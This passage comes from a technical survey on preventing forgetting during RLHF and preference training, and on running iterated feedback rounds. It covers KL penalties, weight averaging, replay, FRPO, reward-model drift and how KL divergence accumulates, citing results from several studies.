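A stronger KL penalty would have been simpler, since it needs no pretraining data. Ouyang's team tried this on the smallest model, raising λ as high as 2, a hundred times its usual value. Performance on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. The penalty in these runs measured drift from GPT-3 itself, so a reference policy that had already lost the abilities did not cause the failure.

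A more likely reason is that the penalty covers only answers to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers, while the pretraining term trains the policy directly on many other kinds of text. This fits Luo and colleagues' argument that a policy keeps an old ability if it changes little on the old task's prompts.

However, the pretraining term cannot replace the penalty. Even with the pretraining term, people rated the answers best when the penalty weight λ was between 0.01 and 0.02, and rated them poorly at both 0 and 2.

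### Averaging the weights before and after training

Few developers have the pretraining data of the model they start from. Weight averaging needs none of it, and it works on a model that has already finished training. If θ_before and θ_after are the model's parameters before and after preference training, the averaged model has the parameters

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after.

At α = 0 this is the old model, and at α = 1 the new one.

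In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared averaging with other remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with public pretraining data. After instruction tuning, they trained it with repeated best-of-N selection. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they fine-tuned it on the answers that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense scores improved at first and then fell.

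The alternatives included:

- early stopping
- penalties on the size of the weight changes
- a penalty on changes in the output probabilities
- a moving average of the weights during training
- LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights.

All the methods reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. At a given reward, averaging kept benchmark scores higher than nearly all the other methods did. In separate PPO runs, it also gave a much better trade-off than KL penalties with weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Most of these comparisons used a reward model's score to measure alignment, so they don't show whether people liked the answers.

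Lin's team also tried replaying OpenLLaMA's real pretraining data, with up to four times as much replay data as preference-training data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Even the largest replay set covered less than 0.2% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, so it may have contained too little of the text that some abilities depend on.

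### Why averaging can work

A simple model shows why mixing the old and new weights can keep most of the reward gain while losing little of the old ability. Suppose the old weights are best for the benchmarks, the new weights are best for the reward, and each score falls with the square of the distance from its best weights. Moving a fraction α of the way from the old weights to the new ones then gives 1 − (1 − α)² of the reward gain and α² of the benchmark loss.

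| α | Share of reward gain | Share of benchmark loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

Lin and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a simplified classifier. Two models trained for similar tasks may rely on different features of the input, each of which sometimes fails. An averaged model uses both sets of features, which are less likely to fail together. If the two models use equally many features and share a fraction s of them, averaging multiplies the ratio of signal to noise by √(2/(1 + s)). The ratio rises by 41% if they share no features, 15% if they share half, and not at all if they share all of them. If the tasks are unrelated, one model's features are useless for the other's task and averaging doesn't help.

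The early layers of a language model represent basic properties of words that most tasks need, so this theory predicts that averaging will help most there. The team divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. It did the same in models trained with PPO and DPO.

Heterogeneous model averaging, the layer-wise version, therefore gives each of three blocks its own α. The developer fixes the average of the three values, then adjusts them to make about 2,000 high-reward answers from the trained policy as likely as possible. This requires no benchmark data. In Lin's tests, it gave a better trade-off than using one α throughout. Using six or nine blocks raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the additional α values led to overfitting.

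Layer-wise averaging raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model trained with DPO, from 8.1% to 9.3%, as judged by GPT-4. Its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The win rate of a similar model based on Gemma hardly changed, rising from 11.3% to 11.5%. These results compare the averaged models with the originals, so they don't show whether a single α would have done as well.

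### Tracing the trade-off curve

To find a good α, a developer can build mixtures with α set to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and evaluate them alongside the two original models. A separate judge measures the quality of the answers, and benchmarks measure the abilities to protect. Plotting quality against benchmark scores gives a curve from the old model to the new one. The developer then picks the mixture with the highest quality among those with an acceptable drop in benchmark scores.

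Sending each request to the old or the new model at random would produce average scores anywhere along the straight line between the two models' scores, which makes that line a useful comparison. Averaging improves the trade-off if the mixtures lie above the line and worsens it if they lie below, in which case the developer should use one of the original models or another remedy.

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces forgetting without hurting alignment. By their formula, this keeps only a fifth of the change made by preference training. That probably doesn't preserve all of the reward, and in the simple model above it preserves 36%. The recommendation is therefore a weak reason to skip the measurements.

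Choosing the weights with a single benchmark is also risky. Lin's team tried an earlier method that tunes a separate α for each of the 26 layers on labelled data, but tuning it on reading comprehension did little to preserve common sense.

Harmon and colleagues' later mapping study found that averaging can fail completely for models whose weights moved far during training. The simple model relies on the assumption that scores change smoothly between the old and new weights, which becomes less plausible as the distance between them grows. Averaging is most promising after a short run of preference training.

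### Replay without the original data

When averaging fails, the next option is replay, which is possible even without the original data. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) replaced the unknown pretraining data with OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. During fine-tuning, they also trained the model to predict the next token of these pages and used a KL penalty to discourage drift from the starting model on the new task's prompts.

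They tested this on supervised fine-tuning, not on reinforcement learning. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of one task at a time. The five tasks included simplifying text, writing headlines and replying with empathy. The table shows, in points, the average drop on six general benchmarks and the gain in BERTScore on the new task. BERTScore measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning. All results are averages over the five tasks, four model sizes and seven seeds.

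| Web texts per training example | KL weight | General loss | New-task gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly below a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned on the general benchmarks. Replay alone cut the drop in benchmark scores to about a third. Replaying three web texts per example with a weak KL penalty cut it to less than a seventh, and the model learned the new task at least as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. A stronger penalty of 0.01 nearly eliminated forgetting but also reduced the gain on the new task.

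The KL penalty worked much better here than in InstructGPT, probably because supervised fine-tuning causes more unnecessary drift than policy-gradient training does. For the same reason, replay might help less in training against a reward model, a setting Riemer and colleagues did not test.

Adding one web text per example doubles the training computation, and adding three quadruples it. The best results therefore require a large relative increase in computation, although fine-tuning on 1,000 examples takes little to begin with. With LoRA, the KL penalty adds little computation and needs no memory for a second model, because ignoring the add-on matrices gives back the starting model.

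Replay can also use answers that the starting model writes itself. Riemer's team tried this but found the generated examples too similar to one another to help much. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a more encouraging case. Drayson fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia's open 120-billion-parameter model, to improve its Welsh, knowledge of British culture and use of a computer terminal. About 22% of the examples were replay, some taken from Nvidia's published post-training data and others written by the original model in answer to prompts from a public chat dataset. Those prompts may have provided the variety that Riemer's examples lacked.

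The new model scored 94.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 93.6% for the original. Instruction following was the same or slightly better, and the model completed slightly fewer harmful tasks in a safety test. Its score on a test of terminal use rose from 43.6% to 52.7%. Drayson compared the model with the original, not with a version trained without replay, so LoRA and a low learning rate, rather than replay, may have prevented some of the forgetting.

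### When later training weakens the preferences

A model can also forget its preference training when it is fine-tuned further. Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant on their own examples, and even harmless data can weaken its safety behaviour. After training on maths problems, for instance, a model may answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Replay and KL penalties can reduce this loss, but a developer who releases a model's weights cannot make others use these methods.

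Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore change the preference training itself. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), looks for a policy π whose reward stays high after later changes. It assumes nothing about the later task except that the changed policy Q stays within a KL budget ρ:

KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ, on average over prompts.

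FRPO maximises the lowest average reward that any such Q could have, minus the usual KL penalty for drift from the reference policy.

Nobody can train every possible Q, but the general inequality from the section on preference data gives a lower limit on its reward. For any positive number τ, which the paper calls λ, setting f = −r/τ and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] ≥ −τ · log E_π[exp(−r/τ)] − τρ.

The right-hand side depends only on the current policy, so training can raise it. With the best choice of τ, some allowed Q comes arbitrarily close to this limit. In practice, FRPO fixes τ and maximises the first term, averaged over prompts, minus the usual KL penalty.

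When τ is large, the first term is approximately

average reward − reward variance/(2τ).

The objective therefore favours policies that score consistently. Reward variance helps a policy learn early in a run, but variance that remains at the end allows later training to lower the reward.

For example, suppose every answer from a consistent policy scores 0.8, while an uneven policy scores 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The uneven policy averages 0.9, so ordinary training favours it. With τ = 0.2, FRPO's first term is 0.80 for the consistent policy and 0.45 for the uneven one. With τ = 2, the values are 0.80 and 0.87, which again favours the uneven policy. A later change of only 0.51 nats could make the uneven policy score 0 on half its answers, whereas the consistent policy has no low-scoring answers for later training to make more common.

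A real model always gives bad answers some probability, and FRPO offers little protection against very rare ones. With scores between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.2, the worst answer gets at most 148 times the weight of the best. A bad answer with a probability of one in a million therefore barely affects the objective, and training will almost never sample it. Raising its probability to 50% requires changing the policy by about 6.2 nats, or 0.06 nats per token for a 100-token answer. A change of this size is realistic, since most fine-tuning runs in the paper changed the policy by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token.

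FRPO is a modification of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. It samples answers in the same way but gives more weight to the low-scoring ones in each group. As τ grows, FRPO approaches GRPO. Estimating the logarithm from a small group introduces a bias, which FRPO reduces by recalculating the estimate with each answer left out in turn. The paper reports no extra computation.

### Safety and helpfulness after maths training

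Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models with GRPO and FRPO on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They used automatic scores to reward safe responses to the harmful prompts and helpful responses to the harmless ones. They then fine-tuned all the models' parameters on GSM8K and tested how the models handled harmful requests.

The FRPO models refused more of these requests than the GRPO models, and their responses were less harmful. The difference was larger for Mistral, though Mistral's safety still declined. The FRPO models were safer without having learned less from the later training. Mistral reached 56.2% on GSM8K after FRPO and 55.5% after GRPO, and the two versions had similar results in general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

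The team also fine-tuned the Mistral models in 48 ways, varying the data, learning rate, length of training and use of LoRA. Safety scores were higher with FRPO across these settings. Helpfulness scores collapsed once the drift passed about 0.3 nats per token, so FRPO cannot protect a model from very aggressive fine-tuning.

The robust objective improves stability but lowers average reward somewhat. When the team fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the GRPO models had the highest safety scores at first and fell behind only as the drift grew. When the later stage was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, a smaller τ preserved more safety but made the model slightly less helpful.

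In theory, τ should equal the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ). With a standard deviation of 0.07 and ρ between 0.02 and 0.3, this gives values from 0.09 to 0.35, and 0.2 worked best in the experiments. But the theory's ρ measures drift over a whole answer, whereas the team used drift per token. For a 100-token answer, the proper ρ would be 100 times larger and τ ten times smaller, so the formula is better seen as a rule of thumb that happened to work.

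A second experiment used a verifiable reward. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, then used LoRA to fine-tune it on 25,000 coding examples. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and on MBPP+, a coding test. Results after the coding stage are averages of three fine-tuning runs.

| Maths training | MATH500 before coding | MATH500 after coding | MBPP+ after coding |
|---|---|---|---|
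| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, τ = 4 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| FRPO, τ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, τ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, τ = 0.2 | 73.4 | 59.3 | 61.7 |

FRPO with τ = 2 kept 22 percentage points more maths accuracy than GRPO and learned coding equally well. Accuracy did not change smoothly with τ, which suggests that some of the differences are due to chance in the maths training. All the FRPO models still ended with higher accuracy than the GRPO model, though the one with the weakest setting, τ = 10, was only 2 points ahead. The team used LoRA because fine-tuning all the parameters substantially reduced maths accuracy, so the protection has limits here too.

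With right-or-wrong rewards, a policy that is always right has no reward variance, so FRPO and GRPO share the same ideal policy, but they weight problems differently. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, FRPO weights a small improvement on it in proportion to 1/(1 − cp), where c = 1 − exp(−1/τ). At τ = 2, a problem the policy nearly always solves gets about 1.6 times the weight of one it almost never solves. FRPO therefore gives more weight to making good performance reliable, which may help that performance survive later training.

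### Choosing a remedy

A developer with a finished model can try averaging first, because it needs no new training. If the mixtures lie below the straight line or lose too much reward, the developer can then repeat the run with a tuned KL penalty and replay. The replay data should cover the abilities that tests show are at risk. Original data is best, but if it isn't available, public text or the starting model's own answers can replace it. If no suitable data exists, the developer can use the parameter protection proposed by Luo and colleagues. Developers who expect others to fine-tune their model later can use FRPO, but they have to apply it during preference training.

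| Remedy | Data needed | Extra compute | What it protects | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | None | Scoring answers with the reference policy, which most RLHF runs already do | Behaviour on prompts like the current ones | General loss fell from 15.4 to 1.2 points in supervised tests by Riemer and colleagues, but the penalty failed to repair InstructGPT's losses |
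| Pretraining mix | Original pretraining text | Eight passages per sampled answer in InstructGPT | Broad language abilities | SQuADv2 rose from 52.0 to 69.9 in the largest model of Ouyang and colleagues |
| Weight averaging | Only test data for choosing α | Evaluating a few mixtures | Abilities of the starting model | Best overall trade-off on OpenLLaMA-3B in tests by Lin and colleagues, but it can fail after large weight changes |
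| Layer-wise averaging | About 2,000 high-reward answers from the trained policy | Fitting three weights | Abilities of the starting model | Small gains on two 7B chat models in tests by Lin and colleagues |
| Public web text with a KL penalty | Open web pages | Two to four times the training compute | General knowledge and skills | More than sevenfold less forgetting in supervised tests by Riemer and colleagues |
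| Replay of the model's own answers | Varied prompts | Generating the answers and training on them | Skills that the prompts cover | Abilities kept in a 120B model by Drayson, without a comparison run |
| Parameter protection | None | A penalty on changes to selected weights | Tasks learned earlier in a sequence | Loss cut from 14.1 to 2.4 points in a 4B model by Luo and colleagues |
| FRPO | None beyond the usual prompts and reward | None reported | Trained behaviour during later fine-tuning | MATH500 accuracy of 64.5% instead of 42.3% after coding training in tests by Sabbaghi and colleagues |

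## Running further rounds of feedback

After one round of RLHF, a developer can collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. The new labels improve the reward model because they cover answers on which the old one had to extrapolate. But each round can also damage what the policy learned in earlier rounds, so the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats the process as continual learning. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, got their best results by keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the policy from the same supervised model each round.

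### The loop

In each round, the newest policy writes the answers to be compared. The developer trains a reward model on the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones, and optimises the next policy against it. Ye and Benton followed the same loop with much shorter rounds, stopping training when the expert's grades fell and then updating the training judge.

The developer has to decide how much old data to reuse, whether to combine the new reward model with earlier ones, which policy to start training from, and which reference policy to use for the KL penalty.

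### Why an old reward model fails on better answers

Suppose answers improve with length up to 200 words and get worse after that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line relating reward to length. If the first policy writes 50 to 150 words, the best-fitting line slopes upwards. Once the policy writes 250 to 350 words, that line ranks the answers in reverse order. Collecting more comparisons of short answers would still produce an upward slope.

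Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this problem is general. If a reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, training it on comparisons of the first policy's answers can leave it less accurate on a later policy's answers than training it on comparisons of those later answers, even when the number of comparisons is unlimited.

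Better answers are also harder to rank. Bai and colleagues measured a reward model's accuracy at 74% on answers from their early models, 70% on answers picked by rejection sampling (another name for best-of-N) and 67% on answers from policies trained with PPO. They had trained the reward model on all three kinds of data, so it was not out of date. They suggest that accuracy fell because good answers differ in subtler ways and the data contain fewer of them.

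The same thing happens with images. In *HPSv3++* (2026), a study of reward models for image generators, the standard deviation of an older reward model's scores for images generated from the same prompt fell from 1.07 early in reinforcement learning to 0.82 later. Some of this drop is expected because the images became more alike, but lower reward variance also weakens the training signal.

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels. A cheaper one, proposed by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons and give each pair the weight

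w = π(chosen) · π(rejected) / (π_first(chosen) · π_first(rejected)),

where π is the current policy and π_first the one that wrote the answers. If both answers have become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much. Ono's team used this correction in the summary experiments described earlier.

The weights can become extreme. If the current policy makes every token in two 100-token answers 5% more likely, the pair's weight is about 17,000, and a few such pairs can dominate training. Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces this problem but makes the correction less complete. With a power of 0.1, for example, 17,000 becomes 2.7. Reweighting also adds no information about kinds of answers missing from the old data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the current policy's unlabelled answers during PPO. This sped up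 learning on a task where the true reward was whether the model correctly complied or refused.

### Online rounds with human labels

In 2022, Bai and colleagues described one of the first uses of the loop for a general assistant. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. They then trained new reward models and policies instead of continuing with the previous ones. They trained all the policies with PPO and used rejection sampling only to produce better answers for people to compare. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, which the team thought might be too small to matter.

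RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, so comparisons collected from one final policy may cover too narrow a range. The team therefore simultaneously deployed several checkpoints from different points in training and different rounds.

To test whether the source of the data mattered and not just the amount, the researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models, and the other used the same number split evenly between early models, rejection sampling and PPO policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is strong evidence that fresh comparisons help, because people provided both the labels and the final ratings, although the test covered only helpfulness. In the main online runs, crowdworkers' ratings still did not match the reward models' predictions, so some over-optimisation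 probably remained.

New labels help only if they show what a good answer looks like. Earlier in the project, many policies gave exaggerated responses to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. To collect harmlessness data, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but not how to handle a difficult request well. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the data, while their helpfulness could still improve. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have workers choose the best reply in future.

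### How Llama 2 lost and regained its rhymes

Meta used a similar loop for its Llama 2 chat model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators compared answers in weekly batches and eventually provided more than 1.4 million comparisons. Meta collected new comparisons from the latest model before each round of tuning, because reward model accuracy can drop quickly on unfamiliar kinds of answers.

Meta trained five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4, it used only rejection sampling, fine-tuning models of every size on the largest model's best-scoring answers. After V4, it also applied PPO, a policy-gradient method, to the model that rejection sampling had produced, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original policy.

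For V3, Meta fine-tuned only on answers from V2. The model got better overall but worse at some things, including writing rhyming poems. Staff noticed this by reading answers rather than through a benchmark. In later rounds, Meta also used the best answers from all earlier versions. It reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

Meta also writes that each new version started from the base model. If so, V3's weaker rhyming did not come from overwriting V2's weights. A more likely cause is that the answers selected from V2 contained too few good rhymes. Restarting from the base model therefore does not protect an ability when all the training examples come from the latest policy. This applies most directly to rejection sampling, which trains on stored answers, whereas in PPO the policy writes new answers throughout training.

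### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

Wolf and colleagues tested the main choices in a setting small enough to repeat many times. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A seven-billion-parameter reward model acted as the simulated judge. In each of four rounds, the judge labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions. The team trained a reward model on these labels and ran 6,000 steps of PPO, then compared the proxy's scores with the judge's on 2,000 other instructions. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

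| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Using everything was clearly best, and sampling was slightly better than using only the latest round |
| Reward function | Latest reward model, mean of all rounds' scores, lowest score, or a model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
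| Starting policy | Supervised model, latest policy, or a mixture of weights | The supervised model was the most reliable start, and the latest policy the worst |

Over-optimisation decreased from round to round. In the first round, the judge's score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and eventually turned negative. When the policy restarted from the supervised model, the fourth round avoided this collapse however the data were combined. When all the data were used, the proxy and judge scores moved closer together each round, but most methods gained little after the third round.

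Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds. Because averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers, the team also compared the full distributions of the proxy and judge scores. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round.

Much of the benefit of keeping everything may come from having more labels. By the fourth round, this option had 4,000 comparisons, while the other two still had 1,000. Gao's reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so extra labels were probably especially useful here. But the amount of data cannot explain the whole improvement, because the fourth round did much better than the first even with only the latest 1,000 comparisons. This suggests that labels on the newer policy's answers help too.

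Combining reward models helped more when they had 160 million parameters. Taking the mean or lowest of their scores then gave results close to those from keeping all the data. Retraining one model on all the comparisons is still simpler than running an ensemble.

### Why restarting was safe but limiting

Restarting from the supervised model discards any bad habits the previous policy learned, while the comparisons and the reward model preserve the experience from earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the latest weights kept the bad habits. They over-optimised in the first round and again in the second, and their average judge score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Their answers had also become less varied, which left PPO with fewer alternatives to learn from.

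As a compromise, each round started from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. The resulting policies improved steadily on average, but runs that had badly over-optimised did not recover. Larger reward models helped weight mixing considerably.

A policy that restarts each round has to repeat the earlier improvement before it can add to it. With a fixed number of steps, it may never get as far as one that builds on previous rounds. Wolf's team suspect that mixing could match or overtake restarting after more rounds.

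The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of continuing. Every run lasted 6,000 steps, and the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so a drift of 200 nats reduced the reward by 0.02 points. A developer who stops each round when an independent judge's score falls would start the next round with a much better policy. The team recommend early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart.

### Whether the reward model forgets

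A reward model can also lose accuracy on old comparisons when it learns from new ones. Bai and Wolf both trained a new reward model each round, so there were no old reward weights to overwrite. Accuracy on old comparisons depended instead on whether the training data still included them.

Bai's team found that reward models trained only on harmlessness comparisons did far worse than chance on helpfulness comparisons, and vice versa. A refusal is often both the least harmful reply and the least helpful one, so a reward model trained on only one standard can systematically prefer the wrong answer under the other. However, large reward models learned to judge summaries and conversations together without losing accuracy on either. Larger models also lost less accuracy when the training mixture was uneven. When the team gave harmlessness ten times its usual weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness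 fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest.

*HPSv3++* updates an existing reward model instead of training a new one. At each step, it computes one gradient on new comparisons, g_new, and another on old comparisons, g_old. If they point in opposing directions, it replaces the new gradient with

g_new − (g_new · g_old / ‖g_old‖²) · g_old.

For example, if g_old is (1, 0) and g_new is (−1, 2), the result is (0, 2). This removes the part of g_new that would have increased the loss on the old comparisons, at least for a small step.

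After this training, the spread of scores doubled on images from a newer generator, from 2.79 to 5.63, but barely changed on images from an old one, from 3.53 to 3.65. Accuracy on the old preference dataset was about 77.5%, against 76.9% for the original reward model. The team had also switched to a newer base model, so these figures don't show how much the projection itself helped.

Setting aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch, as Meta did, gives a simple way to measure reward-model forgetting. Each new reward model can be tested on the held-out comparisons from all earlier batches, which gives the same kind of table as for a policy trained in stages. A drop on old batches matters most when the policy restarts from the supervised model, because the policy will again write the kinds of answers in those batches.

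### When the preferences themselves change

Sometimes a later round trains the model on a different preference, such as harmlessness after helpfulness. Three studies examine this, but all use methods that don't train a policy against a separate reward model, so they provide only indirect evidence about policy-gradient training with one.

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO with LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preferences, one after the other. The table shows how well the model kept the first preference. Each score is the share of test pairs on which the trained model favoured the better answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

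| Dataset | First preference, then second | First preference after stage 1 | First preference after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
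| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The model partly lost the first preference in five of the eight cases and kept or strengthened it in the other three. Training on instruction following alone also improved honesty, and vice versa. The model retained harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the training signal for it was very strong, but not on HH-RLHF.

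Losses were uneven within a dataset too. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the model's preference for the better answer weakened on about 61% of the helpfulness pairs. The largest drops were on pairs where that preference had been strongest, so a developer who checks only borderline cases could miss them.

*COPR* (2024) trained Llama-7B on three tasks in order: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews positively. It replaces the learned reward with fixed scores based on people's rankings, so with two answers, the better gets 0.5 and the worse −0.5. These scores define a target probability for each answer, and later training penalises the policy for moving away from the old targets on 5% of the earlier data. Because the targets are fixed, replaying an old pair doesn't keep widening the gap between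 its answers, as it can with DPO.

| Method | Questions | Summaries | Reviews | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with 5% replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.024 |
| COPR | 0.860 | 0.783 | 0.679 | 0.029 |
| RLHF, retrained on all data | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | not reported |

Automatic scorers produced these results, on a scale from 0 to 1. COPR ended with higher scores than replayed DPO because it learned more, even though it forgot slightly more. Retraining with RLHF on all the data gave the highest averages, but its results varied so much between runs that its lead over COPR is uncertain.

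In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the longest sequence, which had six tasks, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They used supervised fine-tuning followed by a variant of DPO that multiplies the loss on each pair by (1 − σ(r))², where r is the implicit reward gap between the better and the worse answer. The factor is 0.25 when the gap is 0 and 0.002 when it is 3, so pairs the model has already learned hardly affect later training. LifeAlign also replays old pairs. After each task, it removes small components of the weight change as noise and halves the part that overlaps with changes from earlier tasks.

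With ordinary sequential training, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 9.2 points, according to a language model judge. Replay reduced the loss to 6.7 points, while with LifeAlign the scores rose by 1.3. LifeAlign's final average was 57.4, about the same as the 57.0 from training on all six tasks together. Models trained with LifeAlign in the reverse task order also forgot little. With Mistral 7B as the starting model, however, scores on earlier tasks fell by 1.7 points under LifeAlign.

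All three studies treat the old preferences as worth keeping, but people sometimes change their minds. Suppose 80% of old labels favour a formal reply and 80% of new ones favour a casual reply to the same request. A reward model trained on equal numbers of old and new labels scores the two replies equally, because the combined labels are split 50/50. In that case, the developer should relabel or remove the old comparisons instead of replaying them.

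Little is known about how forgetting builds up over several rounds of training against a reward model. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RLHF* (2026), a research proposal without experiments, points out this gap. Wolf's experiments don't fill it because they measured the judge's score for new answers, not whether the model kept its earlier abilities.

### How drift adds up when the reference moves

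A developer might make the current policy the new reference at the start of every round, with each round ending 10 nats from its own reference. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so √KL behaves roughly like a distance. Bai and colleagues used this to explain why reward in their PPO runs rose almost linearly with √KL.

Each round then covers a distance of √10, or 3.2. If three rounds move in unrelated directions, at right angles to each other, the total distance is √(10 + 10 + 10), or 5.5, which corresponds to 30 nats. If they all move in the same direction, the distance is 3 × 3.2, or 9.5, which corresponds to 90 nats. In general,

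total KL ≈ sum of the rounds' KL + 2 · sum over pairs of rounds of cos(angle) · √(KL₁ · KL₂),

where KL₁ and KL₂ are the values for the two rounds in a pair. If every pair of rounds has a cosine of 0.5, the total is 60 nats. If a later round reverses part of an earlier one, the total can be below 30.

The same results hold for the ideal policy from the first section, without assuming small changes, if rewards under the starting policy are normally distributed. Reweighting by exp(r/λ) then produces a divergence of σ²/(2λ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Three rounds with the same reward triple the exponent, which multiplies the divergence by nine. If each round instead uses an independent reward with equal variance, the exponent's variance triples, and so does the divergence.

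Successive rounds of feedback on the same goal, such as helpfulness, probably push the policy in partly similar directions. Bhandari's study suggests little overlap between different goals. Gradients for the second preference were nearly at right angles to those for the first, with average cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. But these are angles between gradients in the LoRA parameters, not between changes in the policy's answers.

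Bhandari and colleagues also report that the second stage's weight change was at right angles to the first-stage adapter. This is weaker evidence, because the adapter's length was between 48.8 and 49.4 in every setting, and LoRA's usual random starting values alone would have a length of about 48.9 in this set-up. The comparison therefore gives almost no information about the direction of the first stage's training.

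The logged KL divergence is 10 nats at the end of every round, whether the total is 30 or 90. To measure the total, the developer has to keep the first model and compute the current policy's KL divergence from it. Bhandari's team similarly always measured their preference scores against the original model, even though the training reference changed.

### Restarting, resetting or keeping the first reference

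The starting policy and the reference policy for the KL penalty can be chosen separately. The table compares three combinations, assuming a strict KL budget of 10 nats per round.

| Combination | Policy starts from | Reference | Drift from the first model after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | First model | First model | At most 10 nats |
| Continue with the first reference | Latest policy | First model | At most 10 nats |
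| Continue with a reset reference | Latest policy | Latest policy | Up to about 30 nats for unrelated directions, 90 if they agree |

With the same reward model and KL penalty, the first two combinations have the same ideal policy. Continuing from the latest policy reaches it sooner if the latest policy is good, but may never reach it if the latest policy is over-optimised. Wolf's results are a reason for caution about the starting point, but they provide little evidence about the reference because the penalty in those runs was so weak.

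If every round keeps the first reference, all the rounds share one KL budget. Three unrelated goals that divide 10 nats equally get 3.3 nats each. Since the possible gain grows with √KL, the possible gain on each goal is about 58% of what the full 10 nats would allow. A tight budget can also make new tasks slower to learn, as the KL penalty did for Luo and colleagues.

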